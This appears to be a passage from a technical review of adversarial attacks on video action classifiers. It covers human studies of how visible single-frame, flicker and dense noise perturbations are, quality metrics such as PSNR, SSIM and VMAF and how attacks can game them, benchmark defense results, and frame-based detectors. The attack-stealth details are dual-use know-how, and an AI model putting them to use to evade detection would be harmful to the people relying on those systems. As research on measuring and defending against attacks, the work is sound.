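One frame can have so much influence because some classifiers don't use all frames equally. I3D's early layers reduce 32 frames to 8 sets of features. Its first filter spans five frames, but the weights on the fifth are on average more than three times as large as those on any other, so every fourth frame matters far more than the frames around it. SlowFast processes all 32 frames in one pathway and every fourth frame in another, and its vulnerable frames are the eight that both pathways use. The version of ir-CSN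 in the test treats frames more evenly, so an attacker gains less by choosing a particular frame. With a budget of 16 gray levels, attacking even its least vulnerable frame succeeded 75.4% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues then tested whether people notice the altered frame. They made 48 perturbed videos from four source videos, four budgets and three classifiers. Fifteen participants watched each original and its perturbed version one after the other, in random order, for three seconds each with a gray screen in between. They then said whether they noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, which gave a false-alarm rate. Participants also compared the altered frames with the originals as still images, shown for two seconds each.

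When participants viewed the altered frames as stills, the perturbations became easier to detect as ε increased and were easy to find at the larger budgets. In the videos, participants' detection rates were below the false-alarm rate. The study plots these rates but doesn't list the numbers. The difference between the two rates is probably chance, since a perturbation can't make two videos look more alike than identical ones. Participants' sensitivity to the altered frame was close to zero, even at 16 gray levels.

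Time on screen is the most likely explanation. Participants saw each still 50 to 60 times as long as the same frame lasted in the video, where clean frames came immediately before and after it. The result also counts against Pony and colleagues' belief that an isolated change looks unnatural, at least when the change is this short.

The test was small, though. Four source videos can't represent the range of backgrounds, lighting and movement in Kinetics-400, and a flash that disappears in a busy kitchen might be visible against a plain wall. Fifteen observers also leave a lot of uncertainty about any one video. Even if none of them noticed a perturbation, the true noticing rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Combining the videos reduces the uncertainty only for those four scenes.

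The attack was also iterative. FGSM noise in the same frame might be easier to see, although it would be just as brief. The participants couldn't pause the video, but anyone who stepped through it frame by frame would see the altered frame as a still, and the larger perturbations were easy to find in stills.

A practical attack might need more than one altered frame. When software averages scores over several clips, the flash would usually have to recur throughout the video. Hwang and colleagues' attack on real-time systems adds a precomputed pattern to 4 frames in every 32, because the attacker doesn't know where each clip will start. The pattern works on many videos but needs a budget of 32 to 64 gray levels. The observer test covered only the attack tailored to each video, with budgets up to 16 gray levels, so the finding that viewers miss an altered frame doesn't extend to the precomputed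 pattern.

### The dispute over whole-frame flicker

The flickering attack by Pony and colleagues shifts the color of every frame but adds no noise within a frame. They argue that viewers may mistake the shifts for changes in lighting or normal behavior of the camera's sensor. They also demonstrated the attack in a real room, using a colored LED bulb to produce the flicker.

"Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks" argues that a perturbation's smoothness affects its visibility more than its size does. The paper illustrates this with two attacks on the same video of someone juggling. One minimizes the average size of the color shift (its thickness), and the other minimizes its change from frame to frame (its roughness). Both attacks fooled the I3D classifier.

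| What the attack minimized | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 2.97% (7.6 gray levels) | 4.84% (12.3 gray levels) |
| Change between frames | 7.45% (19.0 gray levels) | 2.20% (5.6 gray levels) |

Pony and colleagues judged the smoother version less noticeable, although its average shift was two and a half times as large. This fits what is known about flicker over large areas, where slow changes in brightness attract less attention than fast ones. But this is their own judgment of one video, which they posted online for readers to check.

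The juggling video was chosen because it was hard to attack. Across hundreds of videos, flicker tailored to each video fooled I3D every time, with an average thickness of 1.0% and roughness of 0.83%, or about 2.6 and 2.1 gray levels. A single flicker pattern for all videos fooled I3D on 93% of them, but its thickness and roughness were each about 40 gray levels. A claim that flicker is hard to notice may therefore be reasonable for the tailored attack but wrong for the universal one.

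Participants in Hwang and colleagues' observer test easily detected the flickering attack. This is the only comparison of the two attacks with the same viewers, and it clearly favors the single altered frame. The test didn't compare smooth and abrupt versions of the flickering attack, so whether a smooth shift is less noticeable remains open. Hwang and colleagues generated the flickering videos themselves and don't report their thickness or roughness. Their clips also had 32 frames instead of 90, which gave the attack 96 numbers to adjust rather than 270, so it may have needed larger shifts to succeed.

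The two groups also meant different things by noticing an attack. Hwang and colleagues asked participants whether a video differed from its original, and a change in color is easy to spot when viewers have just seen the original. Pony and colleagues want the shift to pass as natural lighting for someone who never sees the original. A viewer could detect the flicker after watching the original but think nothing of it otherwise. To test this, researchers would need to show smooth and abrupt flicker without the originals, mixed with unaltered footage in which the lighting changes.

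### Single-step noise on every frame

The closest evidence from viewers on dense single-step noise comes from an attack on video quality metrics. *IOI* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2024) attacks programs that rate how good a video looks without comparing it with the original. The attack is meant to raise the rating, not to change an action label. A developer could use it to cheat in a public comparison of video-processing software.

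Dense noise suits this metric because its rating is an average over all frames. On one video, taking one gradient step on every frame raised the rating more than taking ten steps on every tenth frame, for the same total number of steps. Altering a single frame can change a classifier's label but barely changes an average over all frames.

IOI starts with an ordinary FGSM step on each frame. It then uses a Fourier transform to split the frame into patterns of different scales, and leaves the strongest unchanged. Finally, it weights the remaining perturbation by local texture, so smooth areas such as sky receive almost none.

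Shumitskaya and colleagues compared IOI with plain FGSM and other attacks on 12 three-second videos at 1280 × 720. They adjusted the attacks' strength so that each raised the metric's rating by roughly the same amount, about 15% of its scale on average. 685 people recruited online watched pairs of videos, one after the other, and chose the one with better visual quality. They could replay the videos or say that they couldn't choose. The researchers excluded another 200 people who failed questions with obvious answers.

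They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that viewers prefer video A to video B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

FGSM scored 1.95 and IOI 2.97. If the scores use the standard form of the model shown here, viewers would prefer IOI to FGSM in about 73% of direct comparisons. The results varied widely between videos. The table gives typical changes in gray levels, calculated from the reported average errors.

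| Video | Typical change, FGSM | Typical change, IOI | FGSM score | IOI score | Implied preference for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 1.95 | 2.97 | 73% |
| Blue Sky | 7.4 | 5.1 | 1.44 | 4.05 | 93% |
| Crowd Run | 5.5 | 6.1 | 3.61 | 4.00 | 60% |
| Rush Hour | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 52% |

"Blue Sky" shows branches swaying against a smooth sky, which has little texture to mask FGSM noise. Viewers told the attacks apart most easily on this video and least easily on "Rush Hour". Shumitskaya and colleagues attribute the difficulty on "Rush Hour" to its noisy background. That may be part of the reason, but the FGSM perturbation was also only about a third as large there as on "Blue Sky". "Crowd Run" is a better test of whether content matters, because the FGSM and IOI perturbations on it were similar in size to those in the full set. The difference in scores on that video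 was small and within the margin of error.

The study shows that viewers care where single-step noise falls in a moving picture, but it doesn't give a visibility threshold. Participants chose the better-looking of two videos, and they could prefer one even if both had visible noise. The published scores don't include the unaltered videos, so they can't show how close IOI came to being invisible. Participants also watched on screens of many sizes, and video compression may have removed some of the noise.

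It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to classifiers. The metric rates each frame separately, so its gradient doesn't encourage the noise to stay steady between frames. Shumitskaya and colleagues describe the videos from earlier attacks as noisy and flickering. A video classifier's gradient depends on the whole clip, so it might produce noise that changes either less or more between frames.

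The other viewer tests don't measure how often people notice FGSM noise on every frame of a classifier's input. Hwang and colleagues' one-frame attack leaves most frames clean, and the flickering attack changes every frame but adds no pixel noise. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this either. Some recent papers use software instead of viewers to assess visibility. *VideoGuard* (2025), whose method perturbs videos to stop AI tools from editing them, recommends budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 and measures stealth by structural similarity to the original. Yet Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed most perturbations at 8/255 in still images.

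Researchers could test visibility directly by showing viewers a mix of unaltered clips and clips with FGSM noise at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gray levels, then asking whether each clip had been altered. The test should include both static noise and noise that changes every frame, since one could be much easier to see than the other at the same ε.

### Noticing a change without suspecting an attack

People can see that a video looks different without knowing that someone has tampered with it, as Cao and colleagues' user study of StyleFool shows. StyleFool restyles a video's colors and textures. Its reported average errors imply typical changes of about 29 to 58 gray levels, far more than any budget in Redgrave and Czajka's survey.

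Eighty participants rated 10 restyled and 10 clean videos for naturalness on a 5-point scale. About 51% of responses to the restyled videos were positive, compared with 57% for the clean ones. The difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the result is weak evidence that the two sets look equally natural, though Cao and colleagues conclude that the restyled videos stay comfortable to watch.

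Another 80 participants saw each restyled video beside its original and said which was real.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified the real video | 32% |
| Chose the restyled video as the real one | 31% |
| Both real | 25% |
| Both unreal | 4% |
| Unable to judge | 8% |

When participants picked only one video as real, they were right almost exactly half the time. They could hardly have missed color differences this large with the two versions side by side, but they didn't know which was the original. They might have scored close to 100% if asked whether the videos differed, as participants were in Hwang and colleagues' test.

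Viewers find some visible changes much less natural than others. *LocalStyleFool* (2024) describes an attack that restyles separate regions of the picture. In its study, participants rated the attacked videos 3.45 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 3.60 for clean videos. Videos from an attack that covers part of the picture with large patches scored only 2.32.

*Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* reports the newest viewer test, which also asked about suspicion. The paper protects videos of faces with a perturbation that causes obvious color errors if someone later runs them through a face-swapping or lip-syncing tool. Forty people watched a shuffled set of 400 videos and said whether each looked suspicious or fake. They flagged 3.26% of the protected videos and 0.8% of the clean ones. The yes/no formula gives a d′ of about 0.56, so participants had some ability to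 tell the two apart, though they rarely flagged a protected video.

If the reported average error covers all three color channels, it implies a typical change of about 13 gray levels in the blue channel, which isn't especially small. But blue contributes the least to brightness, so this change alters brightness by only about 1.5 gray levels.

The other videos in the set may also have kept suspicion low. Half of them were forgeries. Those made from protected videos often had obvious purple patches, and participants called these forgeries fake 90.72% of the time. Next to them, a faint blue pattern may have seemed harmless. People who saw only clean and protected videos, and knew that some contained a hidden pattern, might have flagged many more.

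## Image and video quality metrics as substitutes for viewers

Viewer tests are slow and expensive, so most papers on attacks report quality scores that software can calculate in seconds. The most common are MSE, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and VMAF. All five are full-reference metrics, which compare an altered picture with its original. No-reference metrics, like the one that IOI attacks, rate a picture without the original.

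A full-reference score makes sense only if the attack edits an existing image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) makes this point about a rival attack that generates a new image from a class label, so the metrics compare two different images of the same class.

### Pixel error and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes over all pixel values. It is 0 for identical pictures and at most 255², or 65,025. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

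PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and identical pictures have an infinite PSNR. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev, 2025) shows that PSNR depends on the L2 norm of the perturbation and the size of the picture, but not on its content, so the same noise gets the same score on a clear sky as on gravel.

A full FGSM step changes every value by ε. Ignoring clipping, the MSE is ε², so

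PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / ε)

| ε in gray levels | PSNR of a full sign step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 dB |
| 2 | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 24.0 dB |

Each doubling of the budget lowers PSNR by 6 dB. These scores are the lowest possible under each cap, because no perturbation within the cap can have a larger MSE. Fernandez and colleagues write the PSNR formula with the MSE squared, which would give 24.0 dB instead of 36.1 dB for a budget of 4 gray levels. Their results fit the correct formula, so this is probably a misprint.

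### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures on brightness, contrast and structure. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the average pixel values in a window of each picture, σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances, and σ₁₂ for the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns rise and fall together. Then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

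The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit pictures, keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. The picture's score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical pictures and can fall as low as −1.

Three changes of 8 gray levels have the same PSNR but different SSIM scores. The noise in this example raises half the values and lowers the other half, in a pattern unrelated to the picture's.

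| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on a flat patch | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Noise on a textured patch (standard deviation 40) | 30.1 dB | 0.98 |
| A patch at gray level 128 brightened evenly | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |

SSIM reflects texture masking, which PSNR doesn't. But a uniform shift in brightness barely affects SSIM. Because SSIM compares one frame at a time, it would stay at about 0.998 even if the shift reversed at every frame and made the picture flicker. Hwang and colleagues' participants easily noticed that kind of attack. Many programs also convert images to grayscale before calculating SSIM, which removes most of the effect of a color shift.

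LPIPS passes two pictures through a neural network trained to classify photographs. It compares the network's internal features at several layers and combines the differences using weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. The score is 0 for identical pictures and has no fixed upper limit. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this kind of distance tracked their workers' same-or-different answers well, but Fernandez and colleagues found that for very small distortions, LPIPS captured masking less well than handcrafted models of vision. LPIPS scores each frame separately, so it doesn't measure flicker.

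PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can rank the same attacks differently. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a method that perturbs photographs to stop AI tools from animating them. Among the six methods compared, it ranked last on SSIM, fifth on PSNR and third on LPIPS. The paper argues that PSNR and SSIM score the method too low because of its color changes, which people notice less, but a test with viewers would have to confirm this. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) also found no consistent ranking when it scored a set of image manipulations with the same three metrics.

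### VMAF

Netflix developed VMAF with university partners to predict how viewers would rate compressed video. According to Moscow State University's reference page *Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)*, the original models use six features. Four measure how much of the original video's visual information survives at different scales, one measures lost detail, and one measures the average brightness difference between neighboring frames. A model trained on viewers' ratings converts these features to a score for each frame, which the software clips to the range 0 to 100 and averages over the video. Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric* maps a rating of "bad" to roughly 20 and "excellent" to 100.

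The original VMAF ignores color. Its motion feature comes from the unaltered video alone, so it doesn't respond to flicker that an attack adds. The score also assumes a standard set-up, which Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *VMAF v1* as a 1920 × 1080 screen watched from three times its height. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what someone would notice close up or on a paused frame.

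Adversarial noise also differs from the distortions VMAF was built for. Li (2019), in *VMAF*, lists compression and scaling, which mostly remove detail, whereas an attack adds it. The new version Netflix released in June 2026 includes a measure of added impairments. Bampis and colleagues introduced this measure to catch compression flaws such as blockiness, but it might also make VMAF more sensitive to adversarial noise. The video software company Fora Soft warns that scores from the new version aren't comparable with scores from the old one.

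### How averages hide a single frame

Suppose an attack takes a full sign step of 8 gray levels in one frame of a 32-frame clip. That frame has an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. Averaged over the whole clip, the MSE is only 2, so the PSNR is 45.1 dB, 15 dB higher. A perturbation of 1.4 gray levels in every frame would give the clip the same PSNR.

Software can also calculate PSNR for each frame and average the results. A draft on codec testing from the IETF, the internet standards body, lists this as a separate metric from overall PSNR. The 31 clean frames have an infinite PSNR, so the software has to cap their scores. With a cap of 100 dB, the clip scores 97.8 dB, a result that depends almost entirely on the cap.

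Averaging SSIM or VMAF scores over a clip can also hide severe damage to a single frame. If one frame of a 32-frame clip has an SSIM of 0.5 and the others have 1, the average is 0.984. If that frame has a VMAF score of 20 and the others have 100, the average is 97.5, close to "excellent".

AWS's *Metric analysis techniques*, a guide for people who encode video, recommends looking for frames with unusually low scores. For an attack, the lowest score shows how bad the altered frame would look if someone paused on it, but it can overstate what people notice during playback. Hwang and colleagues' participants missed single altered frames even at 16 gray levels. The average score is also an unreliable guide to what viewers notice, because a short clip with one altered frame can have the same average as a long video with a flash every second.

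### Attack success and quality scores in VCR-Bench

The broadest recent set of quality scores for attacked videos comes from VCR-Bench, which Plinskiy and colleagues published in 2026. They attacked classifiers on 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos with a per-pixel budget of 8/255. The results table covers 19 of the framework's 30 models and averages over several attacks. These eight models show the main contrasts:

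| Model | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 41.9 dB | 0.090 | 92.5 |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 43.5 dB | 0.078 | 95.2 |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% | 43.9 dB | 0.070 | 96.3 |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 42.9 dB | 0.075 | 90.9 |
| TANet | 60.6% | 67.0% | 42.7 dB | 0.100 | 96.2 |
| MViTv2 | 75.7% | 67.6% | 46.3 dB | 0.049 | 96.8 |
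| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 43.6 dB | 0.067 | 94.0 |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 42.9 dB | 0.099 | 96.0 |

Among the 19 models, attacks succeeded least often against TAdaFormer and most often against R(2+1)D. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate on unaltered videos, but attacks succeeded against it more often than against most of the others.

Plinskiy and colleagues infer from TAdaFormer's poor quality scores that successful attacks on it need more visible perturbations. The scores could also be low because so many attacks on it failed. A failing attack continues to the last iteration and may accumulate more distortion than one that can stop as soon as it succeeds. Attacks averaged 18.9 iterations on TAdaFormer and 12.0 on MViTv2. Comparing only the successful attacks would show which explanation is right.

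The quality metrics also rank the attacked videos differently. TimeSformer's had the lowest VMAF in the table, but TANet's had the worst LPIPS, with a VMAF more than 5 points higher. Only a test with viewers could show which set looked worse.

### Why the average PSNR exceeds 40 dB

The average PSNR was between 41.9 and 46.3 dB for every model, while a full sign step at 8/255 would give 30.1 dB. The difference is partly because most of the attacks don't use the whole budget. An iterative attack takes small steps, some of which cancel out, and it may stop early. A full sign step has an MSE of 64, but the average on MViTv2 was 6.04, which is a typical change of about 2.5 gray levels.

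The averaging accounts for several more decibels. An MSE of 6.04 would give a PSNR of 40.3 dB, but the table lists 46.3. For TAdaFormer, the average MSE of 15.68 would give 36.2 dB, but the table lists 41.9. Such gaps arise when software calculates PSNR for each video and then averages the decibels. For example, if an attack changes every value by 8 gray levels in one video and by 1 in another, their PSNRs are 30.1 and 48.1 dB. These average 39.1 dB, but the average MSE of 32.5 gives only 33.0 dB. An average above 40 dB can therefore include some videos with noise close to the full budget.

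VCR-Bench can't show how success or quality changes with ε, because it used one budget for these attacks. Its list of attacks also omits single-step FGSM, whose PSNR would be much closer to 30 dB. The sample is small enough that minor differences between models may be due to chance. If an attack succeeds on 68% of about 75 correctly labeled videos, the margin of error is around 10 percentage points.

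### The defense results

The model averages combine attacks that nearly always succeed with others that rarely do. Plinskiy and colleagues also report success rates for seven attacks, averaged over models, with and without a defense:

| Defense | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AMI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang (DISTS) | Zhang (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 93.0% |
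| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 24.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 87.7% |
| Flip | 92.6% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 14.3% | 92.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 91.0% |
| Rotate | 79.4% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 16.8% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 84.2% |
| Shuffle frames | 92.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 8.8% | 7.1% | 93.3% |
| Median over time | 94.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 94.5% |

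MI-FGSM, which is related to AMI-FGSM, adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step also depends on earlier gradients. StAdv moves pixels instead of adding noise. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling image quality metrics. An attacker who can choose any of these methods would use I-FGSM or Zhang (LPIPS), so the 93% success rate is a better guide to the risk than the model averages of around 65%.

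Rotation was the most effective defense against I-FGSM, but the attack still succeeded 79.4% of the time. Shuffling the frames lowered I-FGSM's success rate by only 0.2 points, whereas in the 2021 study it restored most of the lost accuracy on three of four classifiers. The new tests used twice the perturbation budget and different models, and may have combined predictions from fewer shuffles. Plinskiy and colleagues used adaptive attacks wherever they could differentiate or approximate the defense, but the table doesn't mark which results are adaptive, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from attackers knowing about the shuffling.

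### Computed visibility maps

A visibility map gives every pixel its own budget, based on estimates of how much change the surrounding area can hide. Fernandez and colleagues start with a filter that measures G, the strength of the edges around a pixel. The texture threshold is then

T = 0.115 × 16 × G^2.4 / (G² + 26²)

They combine T with a luminance threshold in the same way as Wang, Feng and colleagues. On a background of gray level 127, where the luminance threshold is 3, this gives:

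| Edge strength G | Texture threshold | Combined threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 15.1 | 17.2 |

For color images, the method divides the thresholds by each color's contribution to brightness, so blue can change about five times as much as green. It builds the perturbation by multiplying each threshold by an overall strength setting and by a number between −1 and 1 that the optimizer chooses. The change at a pixel therefore can't exceed its threshold times the strength setting.

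On one photograph, Fernandez and colleagues compared this method with a uniform cap. A cap of 4 gray levels gave a PSNR of 36.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.91. The map allowed changes of up to 23 gray levels and gave a PSNR of 34.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.94. They judged the changes made with the map much less perceptible, which agrees with the SSIM ranking but not the PSNR ranking.

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested a similar map with viewers. They made FGSM perturbations on one image classifier and transferred them to six others. Plain FGSM at 14 gray levels and FGSM weighted by the map both succeeded 27.8% of the time on average. Ten volunteers saw each altered image with its original for two seconds and rated the quality from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.79 for plain FGSM and 2.88 for the weighted version. A third version, which limited changes to patterns of different fineness instead of individual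 pixels, scored 3.79 and succeeded 29.8% of the time.

The map improved the picture without making the attack less successful, but it didn't hide the attack, since a rating of 3 meant fair quality with acceptable distortion. These maps also come from research on still images. If software recalculates the map for every frame of a video, the noise allowed at a given position can grow and shrink as the scene moves, which could look like flicker.

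### How well scores match viewers' ratings

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, compared image quality metrics with people's ratings of still images. They ran six attacks, including FGSM, on 12 photographs at five strengths, producing 360 adversarial images. In a controlled laboratory, 18 people saw each image beside its original and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

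| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that image metrics are a good alternative. Their results support this for L∞ but not really for L2. All the images were the same size, so PSNR was the L2 norm on another scale, and the two have the same rank correlation with viewers' ratings.

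PSNR's strong result also doesn't mean that it can locate the visibility threshold. The perturbations ranged from invisible to very annoying, and a metric can get a high correlation over that range just by separating faint noise from severe damage. It could still fail to predict whether people notice a change of 2 or 4 gray levels in a particular picture. The test also used only 12 photographs, which limited the variation in texture and brightness.

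A metric can reasonably replace viewers for ranking different strengths of one attack on the same footage, or for rejecting videos with obvious damage. To use a score as a visibility threshold, researchers would first need to calibrate it with viewers on the same kind of perturbation, with similar footage and viewing conditions. They could then estimate how often viewers would notice the perturbation at strengths between those they tested.

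### Attacks that optimize the score

A metric's calibration stops being reliable if the attack searches for perturbations that score well on that metric. Kuznetsov and colleagues turned off VMAF's clipping at 100 and ran PGD on it. Changes of a single gray level raised the score by up to 10 points. One image with a PSNR of 40 dB reached a VMAF of 134, which ordinary software would have reported as 100. High-quality images normally score 85 to 95.

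The VMAF score kept rising as the distortion grew. At around 30 dB, some pictures had noticeable flaws but extremely high scores. Kuznetsov and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until VMAF reached 100, but the resulting pictures were poor reconstructions of the originals. The attack mostly sharpened edges and increased local contrast, which tends to raise VMAF scores. A 2020 variant of VMAF removes the gain from such enhancement, and the 2026 version includes this correction.

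No-reference metrics have similar weaknesses. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud et al., 2023) tested attacks on 15 of them. It reports that metrics based on neural networks predict quality better than traditional ones, but their scores are also easier to raise without any visible improvement. Some of the 15 were highly resistant.

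An attack on a video classifier can also include a quality metric in its search. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) uses SSIM to limit an attack that adds noise to one frame of 40 and shifts its pixels slightly. On I3D with an SSIM budget of 0.96, the attack succeeded on 96.2% of UCF-101 videos, compared with 10.1% for an earlier attack built around the L2,1 norm. Much of the advantage came from choosing the best frame, since the success rate was 51.9% without that step. Under an L2,1 budget, the new attack led by less, 93.7% to 41.8%, so the size of its lead depended on the metric.

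Mu and colleagues cite Fezza and colleagues' 2019 rating study for an SSIM budget of 0.95, but that study measured correlations and didn't set a threshold. The attack adds up the SSIM loss over all frames, so a budget of 0.96 applies in full to the one altered frame. Averaging SSIM over the 40 frames instead would barely limit the change to that frame, because the same budget would let its score fall to −0.6.

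Researchers can reduce these problems by also reporting a metric that the attack did not use and that works differently from the one it did. Multi-scale SSIM, for example, would be a poor check on an attack optimized for SSIM. It repeats SSIM's comparison at several picture sizes, so the attack would probably score well on both.

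## Detectors that look for adversarial frames

Full-reference quality metrics compare an altered video with its original. A platform that receives an upload rarely has the original, so an adversarial-example detector has to work without it. Three methods from 2019 to 2021 rely on consecutive frames being similar, which makes a perturbed frame stand out from its neighbors. Two methods from 2025 and 2026 look for unusual pixel statistics or test many frames together.

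### Checking a frame against its neighbors

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) proposed predicting each frame from earlier ones. The detector estimates the optical flow from an earlier frame to the current one, adds a little random noise to the flow, and moves the earlier frame's pixels along it. The resulting pseudo frame should look much like the current frame. The detector then runs the protected model on both frames and flags the current one if the outputs differ too much. It needs the model's outputs and a flow estimator, but no examples of attacks.

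For action recognition, AdvIT replaces every frame in the clip with a pseudo frame and compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over both directions, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the probabilities of two labels change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 0.04. If they change to 0.1 and 0.9, it is 1.76.

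AdvIT detected more than 95% of adversarial frames across four kinds of task, and each check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. In a supplement, Xiao and colleagues also varied the perturbation size for three of these tasks, but not for action recognition. They report the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one (50% for guessing).

| Task | Earlier frames used | Size 2 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
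|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling every pixel | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Object detection | 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| Object detection | 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| Human pose | 1 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Human pose | 5 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The sizes are on the 0 to 255 scale, but they may not be caps on each pixel value, because the supplement elsewhere limits the L2 norm. Larger perturbations were harder to detect in two of the three tasks. This is surprising because Xiao and colleagues kept perturbations small in their main tests on the grounds that larger ones would be easy to detect. They don't explain the result, but a larger perturbation in the earlier frame may better survive the move to the pseudo frame, so the model makes similar mistakes on both.

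*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) uses a simpler check that needs no optical flow. It classifies each frame separately and counts a frame as an exception if its label differs from those of both neighbors. In the sequence rowing, rowing, surfing, rowing, rowing, the middle frame is an exception. The exception index α is the number of exceptions divided by the number of frames. A video is classed as clean if α is below 0.175, as attacked in a few frames if α is between 0.175 and 0.3, and as attacked throughout if α is 0.3 or more.

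The method needs a classifier that can label single frames, and it needs attacked videos to set the thresholds. Jia and colleagues tested it on UCF-101 with one attack that altered a few frames and another that altered every frame. They report recall, the share of attacked videos that the detector flagged, and precision, the share of flagged videos that were attacked. They plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate but don't list the false-alarm rates as numbers, so the last column gives estimates calculated from recall and precision, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked videos.

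| Threshold for α | Recall | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 95% | 58% | 69% |
| 0.175 (chosen) | 88% | 68% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 70% | 27% |

The paper describes a test set of 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos, but its figures can't come from that mix, because at the lowest threshold they would require 688 false alarms from 500 clean videos. If the set had equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, the chosen threshold would flag about two in five clean videos, far too many for routine use.

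Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, trained a small neural network to recognize perturbed frames without showing it any real attacks. They first removed most of the scene by subtracting each frame from the average of its two neighbors:

transition frame = (previous frame + next frame) / 2 − current frame

If a pixel on a still background has the value 120 in all three frames, the result is zero. If an attack raises only the middle value to 124, the background cancels out and the result is −4, which comes entirely from the perturbation. For noise that randomly raises or lowers each value by ε in every frame, the typical size of the result is about 1.2ε. The size therefore depends on how the perturbation changes between frames as well as on ε.

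To simulate attacks, Thakur and Li added random noise of varying strength to clean transition frames. They trained the network to separate the noisy frames from the clean ones. On UCF-101, it detected about 84% of frames from both a sparse attack, which altered 9 of 40 frames, and a dense attack, which altered all 40. When they trained it on original frames instead of transition frames, detection dropped to 51% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Fixing the noise strength at 0.01 reduced detection of the dense attack to 65%.

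PAT flags a video when it flags at least three frames. This rule caught 92.9% of videos from the sparse attack and 88.3% from the dense one. If the network missed frames independently, an 84% detection rate on nine altered frames per video would catch more than 99.9% of the sparsely attacked videos. The lower actual rate suggests that the misses cluster in particular videos.

On a mix of both attacks, Thakur and Li report an AUC of 94.2% for PAT and 77% for Jia and colleagues' method. Neither paper varied ε, so their results don't show how detection changes with the budget.

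### An isolation forest for FGSM frames

In February 2025, Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues described a detector specifically for FGSM attacks in *A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering of FGSM*. The full title refers to video from autonomous vehicles, but the attack targeted ResNet-50, a still-image classifier, one frame at a time. The main dataset had 10,000 images of natural scenes, objects and abstract patterns, each attacked at five budgets, for a total of 60,000 images. The paper doesn't mention any tests on driving footage.

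The detector starts with the sum of squared differences between an image's pixel values and their mean, which is its variance multiplied by the number of values. It calculates the difference in this sum between two images:

difference = Σ(x₁ − μ₁)² − Σ(x₂ − μ₂)²

The paper doesn't specify whether the second image is a neighboring frame or the unaltered original. A deployed detector would have only the neighbors.

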